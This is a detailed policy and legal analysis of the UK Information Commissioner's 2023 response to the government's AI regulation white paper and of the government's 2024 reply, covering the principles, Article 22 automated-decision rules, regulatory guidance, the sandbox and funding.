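# The Information Commissioner's response to the UK's 2023 AI regulation white paper

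## The government's plan and the ICO's position before April 2023

On 11 April 2023, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's independent data protection regulator, published its response to the government's white paper on artificial intelligence. The white paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), had set out policy proposals for public comment on 29 March. The law firm Ropes & Gray gave the April date for the ICO's response ten days after it was published, in *UK Information Commissioner responds to Government's AI White Paper* (2023), but some references give June 2023. The June date probably comes from the ICO's web page for the response, *Office for Artificial Intelligence white paper* (2023), which lists only the consultation's opening date and its closing date, 21 June.

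The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) reported 409 responses on its consultation page, *AI regulation* (2023). The ICO's mattered more than most because the government planned to leave the regulation of AI to existing regulators, and the ICO's remit covers every sector. Data protection law applies whenever an organisation processes personal data (information about an identifiable person). In September 2022, in *The Information Commissioner's response to DCMS's AI Regulation Policy Paper*, the ICO had told the government that designing, training, testing and deploying an AI system all fall within its remit if personal data is involved. It accepted that some AI, such as climate modelling, uses no personal data, but expected the uses that matter most for public policy to do so. In its April 2023 response, the ICO said it has a "central role in the governance of AI", as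 quoted in Willoughby's *ICO Response to UK Government White Paper on AI Regulation*.

### The white paper's design

DSIT started from five principles, which it built on an earlier set from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD):

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their lives, with continual assessment of the risks.
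- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and why an organisation is using AI, and to understand how the system reaches its decisions, to a degree that fits the risk.
- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly against individuals or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: there should be effective oversight of AI systems and clear lines of responsibility for them.
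- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to contest an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

The government would issue these on a non-statutory basis, and existing regulators would apply them with the powers they already had. DSIT argued that "rigid and onerous" legal requirements could hold back innovation and slow the government's response to later advances. It also said the approach would create no new rights or routes to redress at this stage. Anyone contesting an AI decision would therefore still have to rely on existing law.

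Some regulators had told the government that they lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles. In response, DSIT expected to introduce a legal duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the five principles, after an initial period and when parliamentary time allowed. The duty would bind regulators, not the companies they oversee. A regulator would have to show that it had taken account of each principle, but it could still conclude that its sector needed no action on one of them. The government would not legislate if monitoring showed that the framework worked without a duty.

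DSIT rejected the idea of a new AI regulator because it would "introduce complexity and confusion" and would probably conflict with the work of existing regulators. DSIT wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, since the same technology can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop needs different treatment from a similar one used in medical diagnosis, and a regulator that knows the sector is better placed to judge what each use requires.

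The weakness of the arrangement is that one AI system can fall under several regulators at once. DSIT gave the example of a fictional company that uses AI to set insurance premiums. The company has to follow data protection, equality and consumer protection law and financial services rules, and it delays its product because it cannot work out what compliance requires. DSIT proposed that regulators explain how the principles fit with the laws they enforce and, as one remedy for the overlap, write joint guidance where a use of AI crosses their remits. The ICO was among the regulators expected to write this guidance in both of the white paper's worked examples, on insurance and recruitment.

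The other remedy was a central function inside government. It would monitor whether the framework was working, keep a register of AI risks across the economy, scan for new developments and look for conflicts in how regulators interpreted the principles. It would also write guidance for regulators on applying the principles and for businesses on understanding the rules. Guiding businesses is close to what regulators do themselves, and the white paper did not clearly separate the two roles. DSIT left open whether an independent body should take over the central function in the longer term.

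The Competition and Markets Authority, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom had already set up a coordinating body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), in July 2020. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), at first an observer, became the fourth full member in April 2021, according to the FCA's *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum* page. The founders wanted to keep their separate approaches to online services coherent, and they planned to pool expertise and study emerging technology together. The forum is voluntary, and its founding document, the DRCF's *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*, describes it as a non-statutory body that takes no decisions and gives its members no formal advice or direction. In the white paper, DSIT praised the DRCF's work but noted that its members had not created it to deliver all the central functions. Its membership alone supports this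 point, since the regulators of medicines, workplace safety and equality are not members.

The last main element was a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a regulator advises or supervises a firm while it develops a new product. Sir Patrick Vallance had recommended a multi-regulator sandbox for AI in a review of digital regulation, and the government had accepted. DSIT considered four models, which varied by the number of sectors and regulators involved. It chose to pilot a scheme with several regulators in a single sector and add other sectors over time. It also preferred tailored advice to a test environment with relaxed rules, because it thought advice would bring benefits sooner. The ICO and the FCA had already run sandboxes, and DSIT reported that the FCA's had worked with more than 800 businesses and cut their time to market by an estimated 40% on average.

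DSIT gave itself six months to respond to the consultation, issue the principles to regulators and publish a roadmap for the central function. Key regulators were to publish their own guidance in the following six months. A draft risk register and a first evaluation of the framework were due after the first year.

### The data protection law already in force

For any AI system that uses personal data, much of what the five principles describe was already law. The main statute is the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) that the UK kept after leaving the EU. Article 5 sets out the rules that every organisation must follow when it processes personal data:

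- It must process the data lawfully, fairly and transparently.
- It must collect the data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them.
- It must hold no more data than those purposes require.
- It must keep the data accurate and, where necessary, up to date.
- It must not keep the data in identifiable form for longer than necessary.
- It must keep the data secure.

Article 5 also includes an accountability rule. The "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, is responsible for complying with the other rules and must be able to show that it does.

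Fairness, transparency, security and accountability appear in both the white paper and Article 5, but the white paper's versions are broader. For instance, its safety principle covers physical harm and its fairness principle covers markets. Article 5's limits on purpose, quantity and storage have no counterpart among the white paper's five principles and can conflict with them. DSIT noted that it may be difficult to assess whether an algorithm's outputs are fair without sensitive personal data about the people concerned. A company that collected such data to test for bias would be serving the white paper's fairness principle, but it would still have to justify the collection under data protection law. The five principles also carried no penalty of their own, whereas the ICO can fine an organisation that breaches data protection law.

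Article 22 of the UK GDPR is the nearest equivalent to the white paper's fifth principle, contestability and redress. As it stood in 2023, Article 22 gave people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that had a legal or similarly significant effect on them. In its guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, the ICO explained that a decision is solely automated if no human influences the outcome. Human involvement counts only if the person reviews the decision and has discretion to change it, rather than merely applying the system's result. If software flags an employee's lateness and a manager then reviews the record and issues a warning, the decision falls outside Article 22.

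An automated decision on housing benefit has a legal effect because it changes what a person is entitled to by law. A website that instantly refuses a loan application changes no legal right, but the ICO treats the effect as similarly significant. The ICO takes the same view of an online aptitude test that alone decides who gets a job interview. Recommending television programmes based on viewing habits is unlikely to have such an effect.

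Article 22 allowed such decisions in three cases: where the decision was necessary for a contract with the person, where domestic law required or authorised it, and where the person had given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the controller had to provide safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. Where domestic law authorised the decision, the safeguards came from section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018. Decisions using special categories of data, such as health data, also needed either explicit consent or a substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards. The minimum list in Article 22 does not include a justification for the decision, although it is hard to see how anyone could contest a refusal effectively without knowing the grounds for it.

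The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

### The ICO's reply to the 2022 policy paper

The white paper was the government's second attempt at a framework. In July 2022 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which was then in charge of AI policy, published a first outline, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022). It already contained most of the later design, in which existing regulators would apply a set of common principles that had no legal force at the outset. There were then six principles, because safety and technical security were still separate. The department justified the plan by pointing to unclear law, overlapping remits, uneven powers and gaps in coverage. As an example of uneven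 powers, it noted that the ICO can issue fines and the Equality and Human Rights Commission cannot.

The ICO supported the general approach when it replied that September. It argued that technology-neutral law lasts longer, since rules written for one form of AI may become obsolete as fast as the technology changes and leave gaps. It agreed that regulation should depend on context and risk, and pointed out that data protection law already works this way, because context determines the risks people face and the kind of explanation they will find useful. It also described its own enforcement as "light-touch", with guidance for well-intentioned organisations and penalties for repeat offenders and bad actors.

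The ICO had reservations about how the proposed principles would fit with existing law. It warned that several were already legal obligations for anyone developing or using AI with personal data, citing transparency and fairness under Article 5 of the UK GDPR, and redress and contestability under Article 22. A second set of principles with similar names could confuse industry and the public, whether or not they had legal force. For example, a company might reasonably wonder whether "fairness" in government guidance meant the same as fairness in the UK GDPR, where a breach could lead to a fine, unlike a breach of the guidance. The ICO therefore asked for a detailed analysis of the statutory provisions that already put the principles into practice, and of any important gaps or overlaps between regulators.

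The ICO was equally firm that, while government could play an important role in coordination, "genuine cooperation will need to be led and implemented by regulators themselves". It had an interest in that answer, as a founding member of the DRCF and chair of the Regulators and AI Working Group, a network of 27 UK authorities. It could also cite the working group's information sharing since 2019 and the DRCF's papers on the harms and benefits of algorithms and on how to audit them.

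On Article 22, the ICO agreed with ministers, who wanted to loosen the law through the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, then newly before Parliament. It supported recasting the article as "a right to specific safeguards" instead of a general prohibition on solely automated decisions. The ICO also used Article 22 as proof that contestability was already law. The two positions are compatible, if a little awkward together, as long as the safeguards remain. Organisations would have more freedom to automate decisions, and the people affected could still challenge them.

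The white paper of March 2023 met some of these points. DSIT stated that regulators would apply the principles in line with existing law, and that fairness should involve compliance with the UK GDPR, including its rules on solely automated decisions. It left the analysis of gaps and overlaps for the central function to do later. DSIT disagreed with the ICO on coordination and gave government the lead, at least initially, in partnership with the regulators.

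## What the ICO supported and asked for in April 2023

The ICO supported the government's basic plan and asked for changes to how it would work. It supported having a set of principles and, according to National Technology News' *ICO calls for more clarity before government rolls out AI rules*, agreed that AI governance should be "context-specific, risk based, coherent, proportionate and adaptable". The ICO had used almost the same words in September 2022, so the white paper had evidently not changed the ICO's view of the model.

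The ICO also welcomed the plan to bring regulators together for joint guidance and a joint sandbox. Ropes & Gray reports that the ICO welcomed the central function, while Wiggin's *Information Commissioner publishes response to Government's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports only that it noted the government's intention to create one.

### Who writes the guidance, and what kind

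DSIT expected regulators to issue guidance on the principles, but it also gave the central function the job of guiding businesses through the rules. The ICO replied that regulators must produce guidance themselves, independently of government and in line with the laws they oversee, as Wiggin reports. The ICO asked DSIT to clarify who would do what.

The ICO's reason was that businesses need to know that following guidance will "minimise the risk of legal or enforcement action by regulators" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *ICO responds to UK government AI regulation plans*). A government department cannot give that assurance about the UK GDPR, because the ICO enforces it. If the central function told employers that a certain privacy notice was good enough for job applicants, the ICO could still find it inadequate.

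UK Finance (2023), the trade body for the banking and finance industry, likewise warned that government could not direct or override regulators without a new statute. But it wanted the central function to prevent duplicate or contradictory guidance on cross-sector issues. The ICO's argument is weaker here, since following ICO guidance does not protect a firm from the FCA or the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Government could sensibly tell firms which laws and regulators apply to them and leave each regulator to explain how to comply. The ICO itself suggested that government work through regulators where possible, particularly through the DRCF.

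The ICO also wanted the government to research what kind of guidance AI developers would value before anyone wrote it. It expected guidance for a sector or a particular use to help more than joint guidance on each principle, which might be "too high level" to solve a business's specific problem. DSIT had suggested joint guidance "focused on AI use cases that cross multiple regulatory remits" and gave examples from insurance and recruitment, so the ICO was partly objecting to something DSIT had not proposed, and the research would mainly have changed the order of work.

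The law firm Taylor Wessing's *The UK government's plans for regulating AI* points out that the ICO said little about what would happen if separate guidance for different sectors were inconsistent, a problem that joint guidance is more likely to avoid.

### Fairness and the meaning of the principles

The ICO said the white paper's five principles "map closely" to those in data protection law, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, and asked that regulators interpret the two sets compatibly. DSIT had already said that regulators would apply the principles in accordance with existing law, but the ICO also wanted their meanings to be consistent. For example, a financial regulator could obey every statute and still describe "fairness" to lenders in a way that conflicted with the ICO's description, leaving lenders to work out which to follow.

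Asking for compatible definitions was more realistic than asking for a single one, since DSIT also drew its idea of fairness from equality, consumer and competition law. But compatible definitions would not resolve every conflict. Taylor Wessing points out that the ICO did not discuss in detail how data protection law might obstruct AI, for example by limiting how much data an organisation may hold and for how long.

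The ICO then proposed amending the fairness principle to cover the development of AI systems as well as their use. The white paper appeared to do this already. DSIT told actors at "all stages of the AI life cycle" to consider fairness, and defined the life cycle to include design, research, training and development. It also expected regulators to consider whether firms complied with the UK GDPR when they used personal data to design and train systems.

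The amendment would still have added something, because the principle as worded treats development as important mainly for its effect on the finished system. It begins with the bad results that AI systems should avoid, followed by a request that developers consider definitions of fairness that suit a system's use and outcomes.

Data protection law also requires the processing itself to be fair. A firm might train a shortlisting tool on old application forms in a way that the applicants had no reason to expect. Even if the tool chose candidates without bias, or the firm never released it, the firm could still have treated those applicants unfairly. The ICO's amendment would have brought such cases clearly within the principle.

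It would have added little legal protection, because the UK GDPR already covered personal data used for training. The main benefit would have been clarity, for which there was some demand. The ICO had updated its AI guidance in March 2023 after industry asked it to clarify its position on fairness, according to Stevens & Bolton's *ICO updates guidance on use of artificial intelligence* (2023).

### Who provides the routes to contest a decision

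Under the contestability principle, DSIT expected regulators to "clarify existing routes to contestability and redress" and to take proportionate measures to make AI outcomes contestable. The ICO objected that this is typically a job for the organisations using AI, which oversee their own systems. It suggested, in a response quoted by Computer Weekly, that the regulators' role might instead be to make people "more aware of their rights in the context of AI".

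The white paper was clearer on this than the objection implies. DSIT went on to say that regulators should encourage organisations to offer clear routes of their own. In an annex, it added that regulators' guidance should tell people where to take a complaint and explain regulators' formal routes. Regulators are the obvious bodies to explain those formal routes. The ICO's point is stronger for appeals to the organisation itself, since only the company that turned down an application can reopen it.

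Raising awareness is also a much smaller task than the one DSIT had set. If a company offers no way to appeal, raising awareness helps only people who already have legal rights, because DSIT was not creating new ones.

### Article 22 and the right to an explanation

In the white paper's annex, DSIT wrote that where a decision involving AI has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, regulators will need to "consider the suitability of requiring" an appropriate justification for the people affected. The ICO replied that if the system uses personal data and Article 22 applies, the operator must already be able to provide a justification. It asked DSIT to make this clear to avoid confusing industry.

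The ICO's correction applies to only some of the decisions DSIT was writing about. DSIT's sentence covered any significant decision that involves AI, including one that a person makes with AI's help, but Article 22 applied only to solely automated decisions. DSIT could therefore keep its wording for AI-assisted decisions and add a sentence saying that Article 22 already governed solely automated ones.

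Whether Article 22 itself requires a justification is less certain, because the word does not appear there. The ICO explains its reasoning in its guidance, *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?* People can ask for a review of a solely automated decision, so the organisation has to show how and why it reached the decision. It must be able to give "a simple explanation for the rationale", and its systems should keep an audit trail of the key decision points. Separately, Articles 13 to 15 of the UK GDPR require the organisation to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

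Lawyers disagree about whether these provisions give people a right to an explanation of an individual decision. On a narrow reading, they do not. Article 22 omits explanation from the safeguards it lists. Recital 71 does mention an explanation of the decision, but recitals help with interpretation and do not create rights. Articles 13 and 14 cover what organisations tell people about the use of their data, usually before any decision has been made, when an organisation can only describe how its system works in general. Article 15 uses the same wording as Articles 13 and 14.

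On the broader reading, the list in Article 22 is only a minimum, since it begins with "at least". A right to contest a decision is also of little use to someone who does not know the reasons for it. Article 15 also lets people request information after the decision, when reasons for it exist.

In one of the ICO's examples, an online retailer uses credit scores to decide which customers may pay later. It explains that a buyer's past behaviour and transaction history indicate the most appropriate payment method. A customer who is refused credit can learn from this what kind of information the retailer used, but not which details led to the refusal.

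The ICO's April 2023 statement did not settle this dispute. It said that operators must be able to provide a justification, which a company could do by keeping good records and answering when someone challenges a decision. That is a lighter obligation than giving everyone a full explanation unprompted. The statement was also a regulator's interpretation of the law, and a court could have disagreed.

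### The recruitment firm

DSIT's fictional company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, offers a service that automatically shortlists candidates from their application forms. DSIT imagined that the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission would work with the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate and others on joint guidance for such firms. The guidance could cover what information to provide, how to check suppliers, how to detect bias and how candidates can contest a result. The legal position depends on whether anyone at the firm reviews the software's choices, which DSIT did not specify.

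Suppose first that the software rejects an applicant and nobody reads the form. If DSIT's sentence were the only rule, regulators would decide whether it was suitable to require the firm to justify its rejections. Until they decided, the firm could reject the applicant without giving reasons.

As the ICO read Article 22, losing the chance of an interview is a similarly significant effect, so the firm would already have needed one of the permitted grounds, such as explicit consent. The ICO's guidance also calls for the firm to assess the risks to individuals before such processing starts and to tell applicants that the process is automated. If the applicant challenged the rejection, the firm would have to be able to explain it, perhaps by saying that the software gave a low score because the form showed no relevant experience. A qualified person with the authority to change the result should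 then reconsider it, taking account of any new evidence. The firm would normally have a month to respond.

This affects which software the firm chooses. If the law already requires a justification, the firm needs a system whose scores it can trace from the start, but if regulators may only require one later, it can buy a system without that ability and wait for guidance.

If a recruiter reads each application alongside the software's ranking, weighs other material such as the CV, and makes the final decision, Article 22 does not apply. Neither does the requirement for a justification that the ICO derived from it. DSIT's sentence is then fairly accurate, because regulators could still consider whether to require reasons. Equality law and the rest of the UK GDPR still apply.

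Many real cases fall between these two. In March 2026, the ICO reported on its work with more than 30 employers that use automated recruitment tools (A&O Shearman, *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*). The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a case in which software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is supposed to review all of them, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated. A firm could therefore owe the legal safeguards to some applicants in a recruitment round and not to others.

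Most of the employers thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO saw evidence that they were often making solely automated ones. It also cites a survey of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals, 37% of whom said they automated rejections entirely. The report applies the replacement for Article 22, which expressly refers to "meaningful human involvement", but the ICO says token involvement did not count under the old version either. Employers who believed Article 22 did not concern them may therefore have owed rejected candidates a justification under that version too.

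### The sandbox and the cost to regulators

The ICO welcomed the joint sandbox but again recommended research first, this time into what kind of service developers wanted. It also made several suggestions, described by DLA Piper, about the sandbox's design, based on its experience of running its own sandbox and advice services.

The ICO wanted the sandbox to cover all digital innovation, because innovators are unlikely to work only with AI. A company developing a payment app, for instance, may have as many questions about identity checks as about its fraud detection model. DSIT planned to start with a single sector and had asked which would be suitable.

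The ICO also wanted the sandbox to give advice quickly enough to keep up with AI development. More intensive testing would limit the number of businesses the sandbox could help. Willoughby reports that the ICO saw value in a separate, slower environment for sectors such as finance and medicine, where products need authorisation before launch. DSIT agreed that advice should come before testing, but it preferred a model that offered customised support over several months, which could be too slow for a developer close to releasing a product.

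The ICO proposed prioritising projects by how innovative they were, what regulatory barriers they faced and what wider economic, social or environmental benefits they might bring. A service open to every kind of digital product would need a way to choose between individual projects to avoid being overwhelmed. DSIT's criteria of high investment in AI, demand from industry and regulators keen to collaborate were for choosing a sector.

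The ICO was already leading a pilot, with other DRCF members, of a joint advice service for digital innovators, a forerunner of the forum's AI and Digital Hub. It therefore had a working model to recommend and an interest in seeing the government adopt it.

The Bristol law scholar Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, questioned why several sector regulators should take part in one sandbox when some might have no relevant projects. Sanchez-Graells preferred a rolling scheme under a single AI authority, which would bring in the sector regulators that each project needed. Apart from the new authority, this is close to the broad service the ICO had in mind.

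DSIT said it would help regulators to apply the principles "using the powers and resources available to them", although it accepted that many would need new skills. The ICO warned that regulators covering the whole economy would face additional costs because they would have to tailor their material to different sectors and coordinate it with other regulators. It asked for talks about funding.

The ICO's own preferences would have caused some of the extra cost, since guidance for many sectors takes more work than guidance on five principles. Its request was still reasonable, given how much new work DSIT expected of regulators. In June 2023, Sanchez-Graells observed in *What's the rush* that most new investment was going into research and industrial policy rather than to "resource-strained regulators".

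### The case against relying on existing regulators

Sanchez-Graells and four colleagues at the University of Bristol Law School opposed much of the model that the ICO supported. In their June 2023 response to the consultation, they argued that DSIT had put innovation ahead of the public and treated public trust mainly as a way to get more people to use AI. *What are the main shortcomings of the 'pro-innovation approach to AI regulation'*, by Charlesworth, Fotheringham and colleagues, summarises the response.

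The ICO supported the model largely because of what existing law and regulators could already do. In 2022, it had argued that existing laws apply to AI even though they weren't written for it, and that they need interpreting for AI, as for any new technology. In April 2023, it stressed its independence and its record of issuing guidance, enforcing the law and working with other regulators, according to Taylor Wessing. These are good reasons to let the ICO regulate AI that uses personal data, but much weaker evidence that regulators as a group can cover everything else.

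Charlesworth and colleagues argued that DSIT had not mapped the remits and powers of existing regulators, so it was nearly impossible to judge whether the framework would cover the risks. The ICO had asked for a similar analysis in 2022 but continued to support the model without one. DSIT itself gave the example of AI systems that write wills, which can escape oversight by legal services regulators. The ICO could examine how such a system handles personal data, but not whether it produces a valid will.

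Sanchez-Graells also criticised DSIT's reason for rejecting a new regulator. DSIT feared that a new body would conflict with existing ones, but its framework relied on regulators being able to cooperate, and it did not explain why a new regulator could not do the same. A new AI regulator would share many cases with the ICO, and companies would have one more authority to deal with. These drawbacks partly support DSIT's position, but rejecting a new regulator still leaves gaps between existing remits.

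The ICO wanted to write its guidance independently of government. Charlesworth and colleagues shared the concern about independence but thought the threat was more serious. They called the approach "ministerially-dictated" and warned that government would judge the framework by how well it served innovation.

The ICO objected that DSIT had presented a legal requirement under Article 22 as something for regulators to consider. Sanchez-Graells found the same fault in the fairness principle, under which regulators' interpretations would "include consideration of compliance" with the law. The ICO asked for a clarification, while Sanchez-Graells feared that the principles could weaken enforcement of existing obligations. Sanchez-Graells also thought that a duty to have due regard to the principles would not be enough, because regulators should have to make sure that the organisations they oversee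 comply with them.

The Bristol group also criticised DSIT for assuming that existing law would stay the same while the government was changing it. The same criticism applies to the ICO, which relied on Article 22 while supporting the government's plan to rewrite it.

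## How the government answered in February 2024

On 6 February 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its response to the consultation, along with initial guidance for regulators on the five principles. The response kept the white paper's model largely intact. Because DSIT replied topic by topic, it did not answer the ICO directly, and readers have to work out its position on each of the ICO's requests from the response and the guidance together.

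### Guidance and coordination

DSIT met the ICO's request that regulators write their own guidance. It addressed its paper *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (2024) to regulators and left them to develop guidance for businesses "as they deem appropriate". DSIT added that it did not intend to duplicate, replace or contradict the regulators' work.

The ICO had also wanted to know who would do what, and DSIT answered only in part. In paragraph 24 of the response, DSIT promised its own updated guidance on using AI in recruitment, an area where the ICO enforces data protection law. Employers could therefore still receive advice from a department that has no power to enforce the rules. DSIT postponed a fuller account of the central function's coordinating role to a second phase of guidance, planned for summer 2024.

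The ICO had asked government to coordinate through regulators, particularly the DRCF. DSIT promised to set up a steering committee of government representatives and key regulators by spring 2024, to share knowledge and guide the work (paragraphs 19 and 122). It also announced the guidance to regulators as a further aid to consistency (paragraph 112). It placed the coordination work in the central function, inside government (paragraph 141), although about a third of respondents had said that regulators should deliver some of the central functions. DSIT met the ICO's request in part, because it included regulators on the committee and said it would keep working with the DRCF, but kept the lead itself.

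DSIT merely restated its position on the gaps between regulators' remits. It was still promising an analysis of them almost a year and a half after the ICO had asked for one.

The ICO had proposed research into what guidance AI developers would value. DSIT did not respond to the proposal or announce any such study, but it planned to improve its guidance with feedback from regulators and others. It also planned an undated third phase in which regulators would look for subjects that needed joint guidance.

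Sanchez-Graells thought the February guidance gave regulators too little help. Much of it was "meta-guidance", advice on how to write guidance, and the part on the individual principles listed questions without answers. DSIT also encouraged regulators to cite technical standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, but endorsed none and left each regulator to judge whether they were suitable. Sanchez-Graells argued that regulators would duplicate each other's work and that those with little expertise would adopt the standards by default, which would give regulatory power to the organisations that write them.

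Part of this criticism conflicts with what the ICO wanted, because DSIT could hardly have told firms what fairness requires under the UK GDPR without doing the ICO's job. But DSIT could have assessed the technical standards once for all regulators without threatening their independence, and this would have helped the regulators with the fewest AI specialists most.

### Data protection and fairness

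The ICO had asked that regulators interpret the five principles compatibly with data protection law. In paragraph 102, DSIT replied to respondents in general that the principles already covered data protection through transparency, fairness and accountability, and that it expected everyone developing and using AI to follow existing law. This answers people who feared that the principles left something out, but the ICO was worried that they overlapped with data protection law. In paragraph 113, DSIT noted the concern about contradiction and duplication and promised to keep looking for "gaps or frictions". Both paragraphs restate the white paper's position.

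DSIT went further in the guidance, stating that the principles do not supersede existing legislation or statutory definitions. It also suggested that regulators consult others who have published relevant guidance, and either seek a consistent definition of each principle or explain why theirs differs. A financial regulator describing "fairness" to lenders, for example, would then look at the ICO's description first and account for any difference. This was close to what the ICO had in mind, but it met the request only partly because DSIT called the principles voluntary and left their use to "regulators' discretion".

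The ICO had proposed that the fairness principle cover the development of AI as well as its use. DSIT still tied fairness to "a system's use, outcomes and the application of relevant law". Below that wording, it suggested that regulators consider how systems are "designed, developed, deployed and used", and it mentioned procedural fairness. But DSIT still started from a description of a fair outcome, and it gave no guidance on whether training a system on people's data in unexpected ways could be unfair in itself. DSIT was clearer about the law, confirming in paragraph 102 that data protection law regulates the development of AI systems where personal data is involved.

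Sanchez-Graells found the treatment of fairness far too thin. DSIT had written that regulators' guidance "could also consider relevant law", but Sanchez-Graells argued that complying with the law should be "an absolute minimum requirement". DSIT's wording does not release companies from their legal obligations, but it is careless in a document meant to reduce confusion.

### Contestability

The ICO had argued that organisations using AI, not regulators, should normally provide the routes for contesting AI decisions. In paragraph 104 of the response, DSIT repeated that its contestability principle included "clarifying existing routes to redress" and said that regulators were already applying the principle. But in guidance published the same day, DSIT wrote that making decisions contestable is "ultimately the responsibility of AI developers and deployers" and that regulators could promote the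 practice, which is almost the division of labour the ICO had proposed.

The change offered little to people harmed by AI. Over half of respondents to the consultation's question on redress considered the existing routes inadequate. They pointed out that people often cannot tell when an organisation has used AI and that going to court is expensive. Some wanted an AI ombudsman. DSIT did not take up that idea, but promised more analysis of liability and redress.

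Sanchez-Graells called contestability the "most underdeveloped principle" in the guidance, perhaps because no technical standard deals with it. DSIT made two suggestions on contestability and six on safety. It did not discuss how quickly a company should respond to a challenge or who should review the decision. Both determine whether an appeal is worth making, and DSIT left them to each regulator.

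### Article 22 and the data protection bill

DSIT never gave the clarification the ICO had requested on Article 22, which in the ICO's view already required a justification for some decisions. DSIT's 2024 guidance omitted the white paper's disputed sentence on justifying decisions and did not mention Article 22. This avoided repeating the error, but a business that had relied on the white paper would not have learned that the ICO considered that sentence wrong.

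In the response, DSIT proposed to change the law instead. It called the existing rules on automated decisions "confusing and complex" and said they undermined confidence in using new technology (paragraph 35). The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (DPDI Bill), then before Parliament, would expand the lawful bases for solely automated decisions with significant effects. In return, people would receive information about such decisions and could make representations, request human intervention or contest the result.

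The bill would have considerably changed the rules for a recruitment firm whose software rejects applicants without human review. The firm might no longer have needed one of Article 22's three permitted grounds, such as the applicant's explicit consent, and the right to challenge the rejection afterwards would have been the applicant's main protection. The ICO had supported this direction of reform since 2022.

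The bill might also have helped settle whether people were entitled to a justification, but DSIT did not specify whether "information on such decisions" meant the reasons for a particular rejection or only notice that software had made it. Until Parliament passed the bill, organisations still had to follow Article 22 as it stood.

The omission matters in one of DSIT's examples. A fictional accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys a tool that shortlists job applicants automatically. The firm rejects a clearly suitable candidate, Ms Smith, who gets an unsatisfactory answer from the recruiting manager and brings a discrimination claim. DSIT used the case to discuss whether anyone else, such as the tool's supplier, could be liable under equality law. It mentioned data protection only in a footnote, saying the ICO could act if the firm had failed to process personal data fairly and lawfully.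 Yet if nobody at the firm had reviewed the rejection, Ms Smith could have demanded human intervention under Article 22 and, on the ICO's reading, a justification. Both would probably have been quicker and cheaper than a discrimination claim.

### The AI and Digital Hub

The ICO got most of what it wanted on the sandbox. DSIT had planned to start with several regulators in a single sector, but it decided to fund the AI and Digital Hub, an advice service run by the DRCF for innovators from many sectors. DSIT explained in paragraph 185 that such a service would add the most value by helping innovators whose products fall under several sets of rules. The UK government's *New advisory service to help businesses launch AI and digital innovations* put the funding at more than £2 million, and the DRCF (2023) planned a 12-month pilot starting in the first half of 2024.

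According to the DRCF's *Preparing for launch* (2024), successful applicants would send their questions to all four member regulators through a single point of access and receive tailored responses. The DRCF would also publish anonymised case studies so that other firms could use the advice. The DRCF (2024) set four conditions for applicants:

- The proposal has an AI or digital focus, or both.
- It falls within the remit of at least two DRCF members.
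- It is innovative.
- It will benefit consumers, businesses or the UK economy.

The first condition gave the ICO the broad digital scope it had asked for. The last two resemble the ICO's tests of innovation and wider benefit, although the DRCF did not mention social or environmental benefits. The ICO had also wanted to favour projects that faced high regulatory barriers. Having to deal with two regulators is only a rough measure of this, since a single regulator can impose a very difficult rule. The ICO had proposed its tests as a way to choose between projects, but the conditions determined only who could apply.

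DSIT did not directly answer the ICO's suggestion of a separate, slower testing environment for fields such as finance and medicine. In paragraph 188, it said the pilot would focus on compliance and would not offer product accreditation or access to data, which suit a supervised test environment. It promised to review innovators' other needs after the pilot.

The Hub's design served medicine least well. Respondents most often named healthcare and medical devices as the field that would benefit most from a sandbox. But a company with a new diagnostic tool would not qualify for the Hub if its questions concerned only the ICO and the medicines regulator, which is not a DRCF member. Four health bodies, including the medicines regulator, already ran a joint advice service, but the ICO was not one of its founders.

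### Money for regulators

The ICO had asked for talks about funding to cover the extra costs it expected. DSIT announced £10 million for regulators to develop their AI skills and tools, and said it would work with them on how to use the money. In paragraph 139, it said the funding should particularly help regulators with "less mature AI expertise" to carry out research and develop practical tools.

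That description hardly fits the ICO, which DSIT cited several times as a regulator already acting on AI. The fund was also for building capability, while the ICO had raised the cost of ongoing extra work. An equal split among the 14 bodies DSIT had asked to publish their plans for AI would have given each about £700,000. DSIT partly met the ICO's request by offering money and discussions, but it did not address the costs the ICO had described.

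The £10 million was part of a package of more than £100 million for AI innovation and regulation, of which £80 million went to nine new research hubs. DSIT was also exploring more flexible pay and conditions for regulators' staff. This could have mattered as much as the fund, because some regulators had told DSIT they struggled to compete with private companies for technical specialists.

### Why DSIT deferred the statutory duty

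A duty to have due regard to the five principles would have bound the ICO as well as less active regulators. More than half of those who answered the question about it thought the duty would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates. Others warned that a rushed duty could disrupt regulation, innovation and trust, and advised DSIT to see first how the principles interacted with existing law and remits.

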